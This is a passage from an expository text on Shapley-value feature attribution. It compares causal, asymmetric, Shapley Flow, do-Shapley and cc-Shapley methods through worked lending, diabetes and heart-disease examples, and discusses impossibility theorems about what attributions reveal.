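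The discount fails the second condition. Sales calls fail the third. Both features in the breakfast example also fail the third, because glucose is an effect of diabetes and of the breakfast. Even when all three conditions hold, this effect is the value of a single coalition. The Shapley value averages over all coalitions, so in general it equals this effect (measured from the average outcome) only for an additive model.

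Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, prove a related result for a simpler measure. They switch one yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1, hold the others fixed, and average the change in the model's output over the dataset. This average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities, the independences in the data match those in the causal graph, there are no unobserved variables, and no feature is an effect of the outcome. An analyst does not need to know how the features affect one another, only that they all come before the outcome, which an expert can often confirm. The average is zero for an indirect cause, so this measure would miss a sales call that worked only through later conversations.

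In tests on random causal graphs with 40 to 80 variables, the measure recovered about 93% to 99% of the direct causes when no variables were hidden. This fell to around 70% when six direct causes were hidden and the data contained neither their causes nor their effects. The score appears to count only the true causes found, not false alarms.

Cheng and colleagues also count an attribution as successful if it credits a recorded effect of a hidden cause in place of the cause itself. By this standard, crediting bug reports is correct, because they are a recorded effect of the customer's need. That might satisfy an expert judging whether a model has picked up on something real, but for the manager it is the error that would waste the company's money.

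They propose that experts choose between equally accurate models by checking which one responds to the known direct causes. On simulated insurance claims, a logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6% accurate. The six features that the regression responded to most were all direct causes of the repair cost, but the forest's top five included two about the severity of the accident, which were not direct causes. This is a better use of expertise than judging whether a list of important features looks plausible, but the experts must already know the causes.

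### Crediting a suppressor in an audit

The credit given to carbohydrate intake misleads a patient about breakfast, but it may be useful to an auditor, who wants to know which inputs the model's output depends on. Carbohydrate intake is one of the most important. With a reading of 125, recording 100 units instead of 20 changes the estimate from about 96% to almost zero, and patients are not very reliable about what they ate. An explanation that gave carbohydrate zero credit because it does not cause diabetes, or is not associated with it, would hide the weakest point in the system. Clark and colleagues, who are critical of attribution methods, also say that an optimal model has to use suppressors where they exist. Credit to a suppressor can therefore be a sign that a model is working well.

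Martin and Haufe instead require an attribution of zero for any feature that has no statistical association with the outcome, so breakfast would get no credit. This requirement suits a scientist looking for risk factors, whose question differs from the auditor's, as it does in the choice between the two value functions.

Martin and Haufe identify a weakness in the auditor's position. An attribution looks the same whether the model is correctly allowing for breakfast or has picked up a false pattern that may not hold elsewhere, such as healthier patients at one clinic happening to eat more. An auditor can learn from the attribution that carbohydrate deserves attention, but has to find out why by other means. One way is to try the model at a clinic where patients eat differently. A model that subtracts breakfast's share of the glucose reading should be about as accurate there, whereas one that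 relies on the first clinic's eating habits should get worse, as the cat and dog networks did when the watermark stopped being informative.

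## The case for adding a causal graph

The manager in the subscription example needed to know that customers' need for the product affects both discounts and renewals. No rule for averaging a model's output could supply that fact, because that information is in neither the model nor its training data. Several groups of researchers therefore ask the analyst to supply such facts as a causal graph, which they build into the Shapley calculation. They disagree about where in the calculation to use the graph, and about whether to explain the model's output or the outcome itself.

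### Two meanings of "interventional"

The vocabulary is misleading here. "Interventional" SHAP, the rule that Janzing and colleagues defend, overwrites a model's inputs and leaves the person alone. The causal value function sets features in the world and lets their effects follow. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define it as

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

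Heskes and colleagues start from the same expression as Janzing and colleagues, but they apply $do$ to the person instead of the input fields, so any feature that the known ones affect changes too. Suppose an analyst sets age to 14 in the insurer's model and leaves the driving licence unknown. The interventional rule averages over inputs of which 80% have a licence. The causal rule averages only over inputs without one, because age determines whether a person can hold a licence.

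Heskes and colleagues called their version causal Shapley values because "interventional" already had the narrower meaning. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), however, call the causal rule "the interventional value function" in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*. Two papers can therefore use the same name and formula for different quantities, so a reader has to check what the intervention changes.

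### The lending example in four worlds

In the lending example, the score equals income, which has a correlation of 0.8 with education, and the applicant has a value of 1 for both. The graph can change only one of the four coalition values, that of education alone, which is the average income people would have if everyone were given this applicant's education. The other three are fixed because the average score is 0 when neither feature is known and 1 whenever income is known.

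Suppose education raises income and no hidden cause affects both. The whole association is then an effect of education, so education alone is worth 0.8, as under the observational rule. The causal values therefore match the observational ones, at 0.4 for education and 0.6 for income.

Now suppose income leads to education, perhaps because people who earn more can pay for courses. Giving people more education would not change their incomes, so education alone is worth 0, and the causal values equal the interventional ones, 0 for education and 1 for income. The result is the same if parental wealth affects both, since extra schooling would not change parental wealth.

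Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had proposed keeping the observational value function but averaging only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If education raises income, the only order left has education joining first, so education gets 0.8 and income gets the remaining 0.2. If income leads to education, income joins first and gets 1, and education gets 0. When neither causes the other, the method uses both orders and returns the observational values.

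| What links education and income | Causal: education | Causal: income | Asymmetric: education | Asymmetric: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education raises income | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Income leads to education | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parental wealth affects both | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Each raises the other | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The data are identical in all four rows, so the interventional values would be 0 and 1 in every row, and the observational values 0.4 and 0.6. Heskes and colleagues prove that both older rules are special cases of theirs. Causal values equal interventional ones if hidden common causes produce all the dependence between features, and observational ones if the features all affect one another. A reader can therefore interpret observational values causally only by assuming that all the features affect one another, which is a more exact form of Rozenfeld's complaint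 about those values.

The third row shows a fault in asymmetric values. Education gets 0.4 even though more education would not raise anyone's score. Restricting the order of the features doesn't prevent this, because the value function still conditions on observed feature values. Heskes and colleagues point out that the orders and the value function are separate choices, so one can combine restricted orders with the causal value function, which would give education 0 in that row.

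### Direct and indirect effects

The causal value function also lets us split each attribution into direct and indirect effects, which the table does not show separately. When a feature joins a coalition, its direct effect is the change in the output from inserting its value while the unknown features keep their distribution. Its indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. In the table's first row, education's 0.4 is entirely indirect, through income, and income's 0.6 is entirely direct. Interventional values contain only direct effects. Heskes and colleagues object that root causes that act through other features, such as genetic markers, can therefore get no credit.

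Heskes and colleagues use a tree-based model of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., as their real-data example. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, respectively. Interventional values give almost the same explanation for both days, with nearly all the credit going to temperature. Causal values, computed using a graph in which season affects the weather, credit both season and temperature. They differ between the two days because 13 °C is mild for December but not for October. Asymmetric values put most of the credit on season.

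Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation the most natural, and they cite psychological theories that people explain an event by contrasting it with what is normal. There is no correct answer to check these explanations against, and they say user studies should test whether the explanations suit the people who need them.

### Giving up symmetry

Causal Shapley values keep all four of Shapley's axioms, whereas asymmetric Shapley values drop symmetry. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry is undesirable when one feature fully determines another. Symmetry then splits the credit equally because the two features carry the same information, but an analyst may want all of it to go to the cause. Their asymmetric method can also favour immediate causes by ordering effects before their causes. Both methods explain the model's output.

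Giving up symmetry makes the attributions sensitive to causal arrows that hardly matter. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 when two independent yes-or-no features differ and 0 when they agree. The average output is ½. Knowing one feature leaves the expected output at ½, and knowing both determines the output. When the output is 1, each feature gets ¼. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second changes nothing about the data, but the asymmetric method then allows only the order that starts with the first feature. The first feature's value becomes 0 and the second's becomes ½, while the causal values stay at ¼ each.

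Frye and colleagues' experiment on brain recordings shows how much the order alone can affect attributions. They trained a network to detect epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of 178 time steps, and ordered the steps by time. Importance dropped by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. Each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of a much longer seizure, so the early steps are not especially informative, and they got the credit because they came first. The attributions measure the accuracy gained by waiting for one more step, which Frye and colleagues confirmed by training separate networks on recordings cut off at different points, but they would mislead a reader who took them as the importance of each moment.

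Frye and colleagues' census experiment is closer to what an auditor would want. A neural network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and they placed age, sex, native country and race before all other features, including marital status, education and occupation. Sex had a fairly small value under the observational rule, but with the restricted orders it had the largest value of any feature, about 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex is a favourable case for the method because marriage or occupation cannot cause it and few hidden causes could affect it.

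Frye and colleagues also simulated two sets of college admissions data. In both, women mostly applied to the more competitive department. In the fair set, this alone produced the gap in admission rates, which were 62% for men and 38% for women. In the unfair set, men also received more recommendations from insiders, which the data did not record, and the rates were 64% and 36%. The raw gaps are nearly the same, and ordinary Shapley values for gender are generally nonzero in both sets. Frye and colleagues instead put department before gender, so that gender's value measures what it adds once department is known. This value was close to zero for the fair data and clearly nonzero for the unfair data.

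This is a good use of a partial graph, but it relies on a moral judgment as well as a causal one, because somebody has to decide that choice of department is an acceptable route for gender to affect admission. If the university had steered women towards the competitive department, the method would still return a reassuring zero for gender.

### Credit for arrows instead of features

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, argue that both methods lose information by giving each feature a single number. In their example, the season affects rain and whether a sprinkler is on, and these affect whether the pavement is wet. A model predicts slipperiness from the sprinkler and the wetness. Interventional values give the season no credit. Asymmetric values give it all the credit, although turning off the sprinkler would also change the prediction. Causal values divide the credit between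 the season and the features it affects, so a feature loses credit merely because the graph includes its effects.

Their solution is to assign credit to the arrows of the graph. When an arrow is removed, the feature it points to keeps using the baseline value of its cause. The method turns the arrows on one at a time and averages the resulting changes in the model's output over the permitted orders. The axioms are efficiency, dummy and linearity, restated for arrows, but not symmetry. There is also a new axiom called boundary consistency. A boundary is a cut through the graph that separates the original causes from the output. The credits of the arrows crossing any boundary must add up to the change in output, and an arrow that crosses two boundaries must get the same credit in both.

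In the version of the lending example where education raises income and the baseline is an average applicant, the graph also has a node for everything else that affects income. The applicant's income is 1, and education accounts for 0.8 of it, so the arrow to income from education gets 0.8 and the one from the other causes gets 0.2. The arrow to the score from income gets 1, and the one from education gets 0. A boundary drawn next to the model gives the interventional answer, which is 1 for income and 0 for education. A boundary drawn next to the original causes gives the asymmetric answer, with 0.8 for education and 0.2 for the other causes of income. Wang and colleagues use this to argue that the interventional and asymmetric methods explain different "models", and that the asymmetric one includes the process that produces income.

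Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, criticise Shapley Flow for recognising an independent contribution only from features that have no causes in the graph. Without the extra node, the 0.2 that education does not explain would therefore be credited to nothing. They also object that under asymmetric values a cause never gets credit for its interactions with its effects, as happened to the feature that dropped to 0 above. Their alternative, DAG-SHAP, also treats arrows as players, and they show that it is the only method with four properties they consider essential. Like other uniqueness results in this literature, this one is convincing only if one accepts the properties.

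A diagram that assigns credit to each arrow in a causal graph gives an engineer more information than a list of numbers. However, it requires the full graph and may be hard to read with twenty features.

### Explaining the outcome itself

The methods so far explain the output of a model. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, explain the outcome, with the value function

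$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

The results are called do-Shapley values. $Y$ can be an actual outcome, such as whether a customer renews, and then no prediction model is needed. If $Y$ is the output of a model, the formula becomes the causal Shapley value again.

The difference shows if education affects repayment in a way the lender's score ignores. Suppose education raises income as before, and a measure of ability to repay equals income plus half of education, perhaps because educated borrowers manage debt better. Setting education to 1 then raises average ability by 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, setting income to 1 raises it by 1, and setting both raises it by 1.5. The do-Shapley values are

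$$\phi_{\text{education}} = \tfrac12(1.3) + \tfrac12(1.5-1) = 0.9, \qquad \phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(1.5-1.3) = 0.6$$

With the same graph, education's attribution for the lender's score was 0.4. An explanation of the score would miss more than half of education's contribution to repayment.

Do-Shapley values satisfy the four axioms, though Jung and colleagues derive the values from a slightly different list. They replace additivity with the requirement that the sum of the attributions for any group of features be as close as possible to the effect of setting that group. They prove that only do-Shapley values satisfy their list.

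The do-Shapley values add up to the average outcome among people set to these feature values, which generally differs from what happened to one person. For example, a borrower with excellent prospects may still default. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* accounts for this difference by treating random noise as an extra player. If the noise is added to the outcome and no hidden variable affects both the outcome and another variable, the noise's value is exactly the difference between the actual and the expected outcome, and the other values don't change.

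### Estimating do-Shapley values

Most data come without experiments, so the analyst has to rewrite each $do$ expression in terms of observed quantities. The 2025 paper's salary example has age affecting education and salary. The average salary after giving everyone education level $e$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(e)] = \mathbb{E}_A\bigl[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid e, A]\bigr]$$

To compute it, we predict salary at education $e$ for each age $A$, then average the predictions over the ages in the whole population instead of the ages of people with that education. Jung and colleagues developed three estimators. The most robust uses double machine learning, the method that recovered the true effect of advertising in the subscription data. In their simulations, the estimators behaved as the theory predicts. But each coalition can need a different formula with its own fitted models.

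The 2025 approach fits one model of the whole system, with a learned equation for each variable given its causes, and uses it to simulate every intervention. The researchers tested this on synthetic data for which they could compute the correct do-Shapley values, in 30 repetitions of 1,000 cases each. They compared four ways of learning the equations. Those that fitted the data better also gave more accurate do-Shapley values, and a purely linear system did worst. The conclusions held when the researchers hid one confounder in a setting where the effects could still be calculated. Interventional values, which estimate a different quantity, differed substantially from the correct do-Shapley values. All four versions had the correct graph, so the experiment shows that the method works under that condition.

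The graph can also reduce computation. If education affects the score only through income, setting both has the same effect as setting income alone, so only three of the four coalitions need a calculation. On random graphs with up to 20 features and about a tenth of the possible arrows, this kind of reduction removed up to about 90% of the coalitions. In one case with 100 features, it cut the running time from 26 to 21 minutes. Witter and colleagues find all the distinct coalitions directly and compute exact values from them. In graphs learned from real datasets, the number of distinct coalitions was usually well below the theoretical maximum.

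### Observing the feature and intervening on the rest

Do-Shapley values have little to offer in diagnosis. Neither a glucose reading nor a patient's breakfast causes diabetes, so setting them changes nothing and both get zero. Martin and Haufe want to credit the reading but not the breakfast, so their cc-Shapley values (for "causal context") treat the feature under study differently from the features already in the coalition:

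$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid X_j, do(S)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(S)\bigr]$$

The method observes feature $j$ and sets the others, then averages the resulting differences with the usual Shapley weights. Setting a collider, unlike observing it, does not create an association between its causes, so carbohydrate gets an attribution of zero. The attributions explain the outcome rather than a particular model.

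cc-Shapley values lose efficiency because the differences no longer come from a single game. In the lending example where income leads to education, with the score as the outcome, observing education alone raises the expected score by 0.8 but adds nothing once somebody sets income, so education gets 0.4. Observing income raises the expected score by 1 whether or not somebody has set education, so income gets 1. The attributions total 1.4 for a score of 1. Education also gets credit although it doesn't affect income. A cc-Shapley value measures association without one kind of distortion, not a causal effect.

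Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features. They compared one feature's coefficient before and after adding a second feature as context. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it often changed the coefficient a great deal, but setting its value left the coefficient almost unchanged. An algorithm recovered the causal graphs from the data. It could infer the direction of the arrows because the systems were linear with non-normal noise.

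In their body mass index simulation, cc-Shapley values gave a high index positive credit, while observational values made it look protective. A second experiment used published measurements with a known causal graph to predict the level of one protein from others. In a single-feature analysis, high levels of the protein PKC went with slightly higher levels of the target. Observational Shapley values made the relationship mixed or negative, and cc-Shapley values kept it slightly positive. Nobody knows the correct attribution for the protein data, so agreement with the single-feature analysis is weak evidence. The definition also guarantees that agreement when the context features affect neither the outcome nor the feature under study.

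### What a causal value of zero means

Raskutti and colleagues distinguish the kind of irrelevance a method targets from the kind that a value of zero establishes. A causal Shapley value of zero does not establish causal irrelevance in their sense, because effects in opposite directions can cancel.

The formula that Heskes and colleagues give for linear models makes it easy to build an example. Let education raise income as before, but change the lender's score to income minus 0.4 times education. For an applicant at 1 on both, the score is 0.6. Education alone is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, since it raises income and lowers the score directly. Income alone is worth 1. The causal value of education is then

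$$\phi_{\text{education}} = \tfrac12(0.4-0) + \tfrac12(0.6-1) = 0$$

Education's attribution is zero for every applicant. Yet giving everyone one standard deviation more education would raise the average score by 0.4, so education does have a causal effect on the score.

Conversely, a causally irrelevant feature can have a nonzero causal Shapley value. If the score is income minus 0.8 times education, education's direct and indirect effects cancel exactly. Assuming education affects income linearly, setting education leaves the whole distribution of scores unchanged, so education is causally irrelevant. Its causal Shapley value is still −0.4, because the Shapley average includes the order in which income is fixed first and education can then only lower the score.

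The split into direct and indirect effects exposes such cancellation. In the first example, the direct part is −0.4 and the indirect part is +0.4, which is much more informative than a zero. Jung and colleagues' axioms guarantee that a feature gets zero if setting it makes no difference, whatever combination of the other features is also set. They do not guarantee the converse, so a feature with a zero may still have an effect.

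### When the graph is uncertain

All these methods need causal information that the data cannot fully supply. Frye and colleagues say that a full causal model is exceedingly rare in machine learning, where datasets often have hundreds or thousands of features, and that algorithms for learning graphs from data vary greatly in performance. Their method therefore accepts a partial order, such as age before education. *shapr* (2025) describes R and Python software for both this method and causal Shapley values. The software requires users to put features into ordered groups and, for causal Shapley values, to state which groups are subject to confounding. Do-Shapley and cc-Shapley values generally require the full graph.

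In the lending example, a lender who wants education to get no credit could argue that income leads to education, and a regulator could argue the reverse. The applicants' data fit both graphs, so the dispute over the attribution becomes a dispute over the graph. This is an improvement in one respect, because the assumption is now written down and an economist can challenge it. An analyst can also compute the values under every plausible graph and report the range, since a single number would hide the uncertainty if the range is wide. Here, education's causal value would range from 0 to 0.4.

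Hidden confounders are harder to deal with because an association is often partly causal and partly confounded. Education probably raises income, and parental wealth probably affects both. Suppose 0.5 of the 0.8 is the effect of education. Education alone is then worth 0.5, and the causal values are 0.25 for education and 0.75 for income. The groups that Heskes and colleagues use cannot represent this mixture. They can only attribute the whole association to education, with an arrow from education to income, or none of it, with a confounded group. A complete graph can represent the mixture, but neither the graph nor more data of the same kind would supply the 0.5.

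Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values can be calculated from observational data if no chain of hidden common causes connects a variable to something it directly affects. The lending mixture violates that condition, as does the subscription data without a record of customers' need. Jung and colleagues use the subscription example to motivate their method, but they include need among the recorded features. Witter and colleagues show that checking whether each feature's individual effect can be calculated is enough to determine whether all the coalition values can be. The check takes little computation, but it takes the graph as given, so it cannot reveal a confounder missing from the graph.

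Errors in the graph cause errors in the values. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal relationships would cancel the benefits of their method, and recommend having an expert verify them. If the analyst draws the arrow from education to income but parental wealth is the real explanation, education's causal value is wrong by 0.4, and its asymmetric value is wrong by 0.8 against the causal answer. When a mistaken arrow is weak, it distorts causal values less than asymmetric ones, as the example with the zero-strength arrow showed. Mistakes in the fitted equations add further error, and the 2025 do-Shapley paper acknowledges that its approach lacks the protection against misspecified models that some formula-based estimators have.

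A graph also does not remove the off-data problem. Suppose a 40-year-old customer has a driving licence. Age affects whether someone has a licence and not the reverse, so when the analyst sets the licence and leaves age unknown, the causal rule draws ages from the whole population. The model again has to price 14-year-olds with driving licences.

An audit may not need a causal graph. An examiner can answer simpler questions with interventional values and the average scores of different groups, which are the same in all four worlds, so for these questions a graph would only add a possible source of error. The graph becomes necessary when the rules allow some routes of influence and forbid others, as with department choice in the admissions data. To judge whether a difference between men and women arose through a permitted route, an examiner has to assume a causal graph, even without drawing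 it.

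## Whether a Shapley value tells you how the prediction would change

People who see a large positive attribution for income tend to infer that entering a higher income would raise the model's score. This inference assumes nothing about causes in the world, because it concerns only the model's output for a different input. It can still be wrong, even when the attribution is exact and the features are independent, which makes the interventional and observational value functions agree.

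### Two features multiplied together

Take the product of two independent features that each average 0, $f = x_1 x_2$. As in the example by Kumar and colleagues, each feature gets half of the prediction:

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac12\, x_1 x_2$$

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Prediction | Attribution to $x_1$ | Prediction if $x_1$ rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | +0.5 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −0.5 | −2 |
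| (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the first feature has the same value, 1, but opposite attributions, and the sign of each attribution happens to match whether the prediction rises or falls when the feature is raised. In the last two rows, the sign doesn't match. At (−1, −1), for example, the first feature has a positive attribution, but raising it lowers the prediction.

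The size of the attribution is misleading too. At (1, 1), moving the first feature back to its average of 0 lowers the prediction from 1 to 0, which is twice that feature's attribution of 0.5. The second feature's attribution also falls from 0.5 to 0, which accounts for the other half of the drop, even though the second feature's value hasn't changed.

Bordt and von Luxburg point out that, contrary to a common belief, Shapley values are unrelated to the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. The calculation keeps some of the person's values and replaces the others, so it doesn't measure how the output would change if a value were slightly different.

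### A patient aged 43

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, follow the same problem through a medical case. A doctor uses a model that predicts chronic heart disease and wants to understand its predictions (not what causes the disease). One patient is 43, and the interventional attribution for age is −0.22. They describe three conclusions that the doctor might naturally draw:

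- Stability: similar patients of about this age have a similar attribution for age.
- Extrapolation: a 53-year-old patient has an attribution of 0 for age, so the 43-year-old would have a higher predicted risk if they were older.
- Monotonicity: attributions for age rise with age, so predicted risk rises with age.

The last two come from a dependence plot, which shows each patient as a dot, with age on one axis and the attribution for age on the other.

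The inference that attributions are stable roughly holds for a model built from 100 shallow trees, where most patients around 43 have attributions between −0.3 and −0.1. Günther and colleagues also trained a random forest with trees of unlimited depth on the same data. In that model, a patient's nearest neighbours included people of nearly the same age with attributions of opposite signs. Attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so they can be stable only if the prediction is stable. A doctor who sees only one attribution can't tell which kind of model produced it.

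Extrapolation can fail even where the plot looks orderly. In one neighbourhood of patients, the attributions for age rose with age, but when Günther and colleagues increased one patient's age and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell. The plot shows only age's term in the sum of attributions, and changing age can also change the other terms. The researchers suspect this happened with exercise-induced angina (chest pain during exercise), among other features. Its attribution varied from 0.3 to 0.5 among the neighbours who had it, so the attribution must depend on something besides angina, possibly age.

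In the product model, a person with the values (1, −1) has an attribution of −0.5 for the first feature, and a person with (2, −0.25) has an attribution of −0.25. The plotted attribution therefore rises as the first feature goes from 1 to 2, but changing the first person's value from 1 to 2 lowers their prediction from −1 to −2. Inferring monotonicity from the plot fails for the same reason, because it applies the extrapolation inference to every patient and every age.

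### Why additive models are the exception

Interventional attributions recover the separate terms of an additive model, so the dots of a dependence plot lie on the model's own curve for that feature, shifted up or down. If the heart model were additive, raising the patient's age from 43 to 53 would raise the score by exactly 0.22. (Observational values generally don't allow this inference.)

Conversely, if every attribution depends only on its own feature, the model is additive, because the prediction is the sum of the attributions plus a constant.

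Few useful models are exactly additive, so Günther and colleagues prove an approximate version for a region $U$ of similar patients. Suppose that for each of the $d$ features, the attribution $\Phi_j$ varies little among patients with the same value of that feature:

$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim U}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\Phi_j(X) \mid X_j)\bigr] \le \varepsilon$$

Then an additive model $g$ exists with

$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim U}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr] \le d^2 \varepsilon$$

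Each curve in $g$ is the average attribution at a given value of the feature, and can be estimated by drawing a smooth line through the dependence plot. The error of $g$ is the sum of $d$ differences, one per feature, between the attribution and its curve. Squaring that sum gives $d^2$ products, each averaging at most $\varepsilon$.

The product model reaches this bound. If both features have a variance of 1, the attribution has a variance of ¼ at a typical value of the feature, so the bound is 4 × ¼ = 1. The best additive approximation is 0 everywhere, and its mean squared error is also 1.

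The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose a model has ten features and each attribution typically strays 0.05 from its curve, little enough that the plots look tidy. The bound then allows a typical error of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 in the prediction, more than twice the patient's attribution for age. The actual error would usually be much smaller, since the ten deviations are rarely all in the same direction.

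Conversely, if an additive model stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere, including on the off-data inputs that the interventional rule creates, then the variance of each attribution given the value of its own feature averages at most $4\varepsilon^2$.

Another response is to report interactions separately. Bordt and von Luxburg define $n$-Shapley values, which give credit to groups of up to $n$ features. With $n = 2$, the product model's whole output goes to the pair and each feature alone gets 0, so a reader can at least see that neither feature has an effect of its own. But with 13 features there are 78 pairs, and a random forest they examined depended on interactions among many more than two features.

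### What one attribution rules out

The idea that these explanations fail for complex models goes back to Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They ask what an explanation adds to what somebody already learns about a model from its prediction. The person starts with a family of possible models, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. The prediction rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if the models left over are less flexible as a group than those left by the prediction alone. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best model in a group can match random labels on $n$ randomly drawn cases.

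By this definition, interventional Shapley values are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. The attributions for a person depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that person. If the features are continuous, $n$ randomly drawn people will almost surely share no exact value with this person. The attributions then don't rule out any predictions for those $n$ people, because a deep enough tree can put each of them in a separate tiny box, give them any prediction, and still produce the same attributions for the original person.

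The result holds even for additive models whose curves are deep trees. A single explanation gives one point on each curve, and the curve can take any value right next to that point if nothing limits its jumps. To read the curve, you need a plot of many points and some assurance that the curve is reasonably smooth between them.

For trees of limited depth, however, Shapley values are informative if there are enough cases. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves. If it uses all of them to match the labels of other cases, it has none left to produce the average output that the attributions determine.

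Günther and colleagues reject the objection that an explanation is only meant to account for a single decision, not to help anyone reconstruct the model. They argue that explanation algorithms themselves run the model on other inputs, and that judging each explanation in isolation is very hard. This seems right for the inference at issue here, since "a higher income would raise the score" is a claim about another input.

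Their definition is very easy to satisfy, though. In the 2026 paper they prove that Shapley values become informative if the provider guarantees that the values are stable in some region around the person. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the person scores 0.6, it is enough that the tolerances for all the features add up to less than 0.6. With a total of 0.5, similar people could score anywhere from 0.1 to 1. Such a guarantee excludes some models, but it would not help an applicant much.

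### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) tests the inference about change more directly. A user sees an attribution and must choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the person's value of a feature, for example whether the output rises or falls. The theorem covers every method that is complete (the paper's term for efficient) and linear (in an additive model, a feature's attribution is what it would be if its own term were the whole model). Interventional Shapley values meet both conditions, but observational ones generally aren't linear when features are correlated, so the theorem as stated does not cover them.

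The theorem is easiest to see with one feature, where completeness makes the attribution equal to $f(x)$ minus the average output. However the model behaves in a small window around $x$, whether rising, falling or flat, changing it outside the window can move the average, and so the attribution, to any number. Every attribution is therefore compatible with every local behaviour. The same argument works with more features, using a model that ignores all but one of them.

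So no rule for reading the attribution can beat guessing across all the models considered. If a rule correctly classifies every rising model at least 80% of the time, it also classifies some falling models as rising at least 80% of the time. The proof requires a model family that includes simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do, and some baseline data outside the window.

Trained models may be better behaved than the ones in this worst-case proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed a very simple family, $f(x) = a x^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, and with a baseline for which $x^n$ averages between ½ and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the models. For example, if $n = 2$ and the baseline has mean 0 and variance 0.6, the attribution is $0.4a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$.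 With $a = 1$, the attribution is −0.6, yet raising $x$ raises the output. The signs differ for every $a$ between 0.5 and 2.5, which is about 30% of the models.

They then trained ten ordinary neural networks on each of five tables of data and three sets of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they moved features up and down by up to a tenth of their range and recorded the network's output. They tested how well an attribution predicted whether raising a feature helped more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

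The comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP, because the questions concern small changes and SHAP compares a person with the whole population. But a reader deciding whether to write a slightly different number on a form needs to know the effect of a small change. Sarpong and Commey take the theorem as a reason to treat choosing a method as choosing axioms. That would help settle arguments about which method to use, but a reader who knows that the attribution is complete and linear still can't tell which way the prediction will move.

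To find out how a prediction would change at a different age, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the age and running the model again. If the output can change no faster than the feature, their formula gives about a 92% chance of detecting, within five runs, that a 5% change in the feature can move the output by 1%, with no false alarms. But checking ten features that may vary together takes about 20,000 runs.

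*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a separate limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Retraining can produce equally good models, some relying more on one of two correlated features and some relying more on the other. A ranking that stays the same across these models must either be wrong about some of them or leave the two features unranked.

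### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

Huang and Marques-Silva object that exact Shapley values can give more importance to an irrelevant feature than to a relevant one. They define relevance using logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the person's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed.

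Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, work through a small decision tree with four yes-or-no features. From its truth table, the tree returns 1 only if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. Take the case in which all four are 0, so the prediction is 0. The last three features alone guarantee this, and the first is irrelevant. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the average output is 3/16, and the Shapley values are:

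| Feature | Relevant to this prediction? | Shapley value | Prediction if this feature changes to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | +0.172 | 0 |
| Each of the other three | Yes | −0.120 | 1 |

The first feature has the largest attribution, but it is the only one you could change without changing the prediction. It gets credit because it is 0 in all three inputs that return 1. Learning that it is 0 therefore doubles the expected output, from 3/16 to 3/8, even though the actual output is 0.

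A defender could reply that the signs resolve this, since the first feature pushed towards 1 and the others towards 0, so nobody should name the first as a reason for the 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this reply because the first feature plays no part in setting the prediction to 0 or in changing it. They also give a more general answer with their count of all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features.

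| What happened | Share of functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature got a nonzero value | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| The same, and both had the same sign | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| An irrelevant feature outranked all others | 1.9% | 0.16% |

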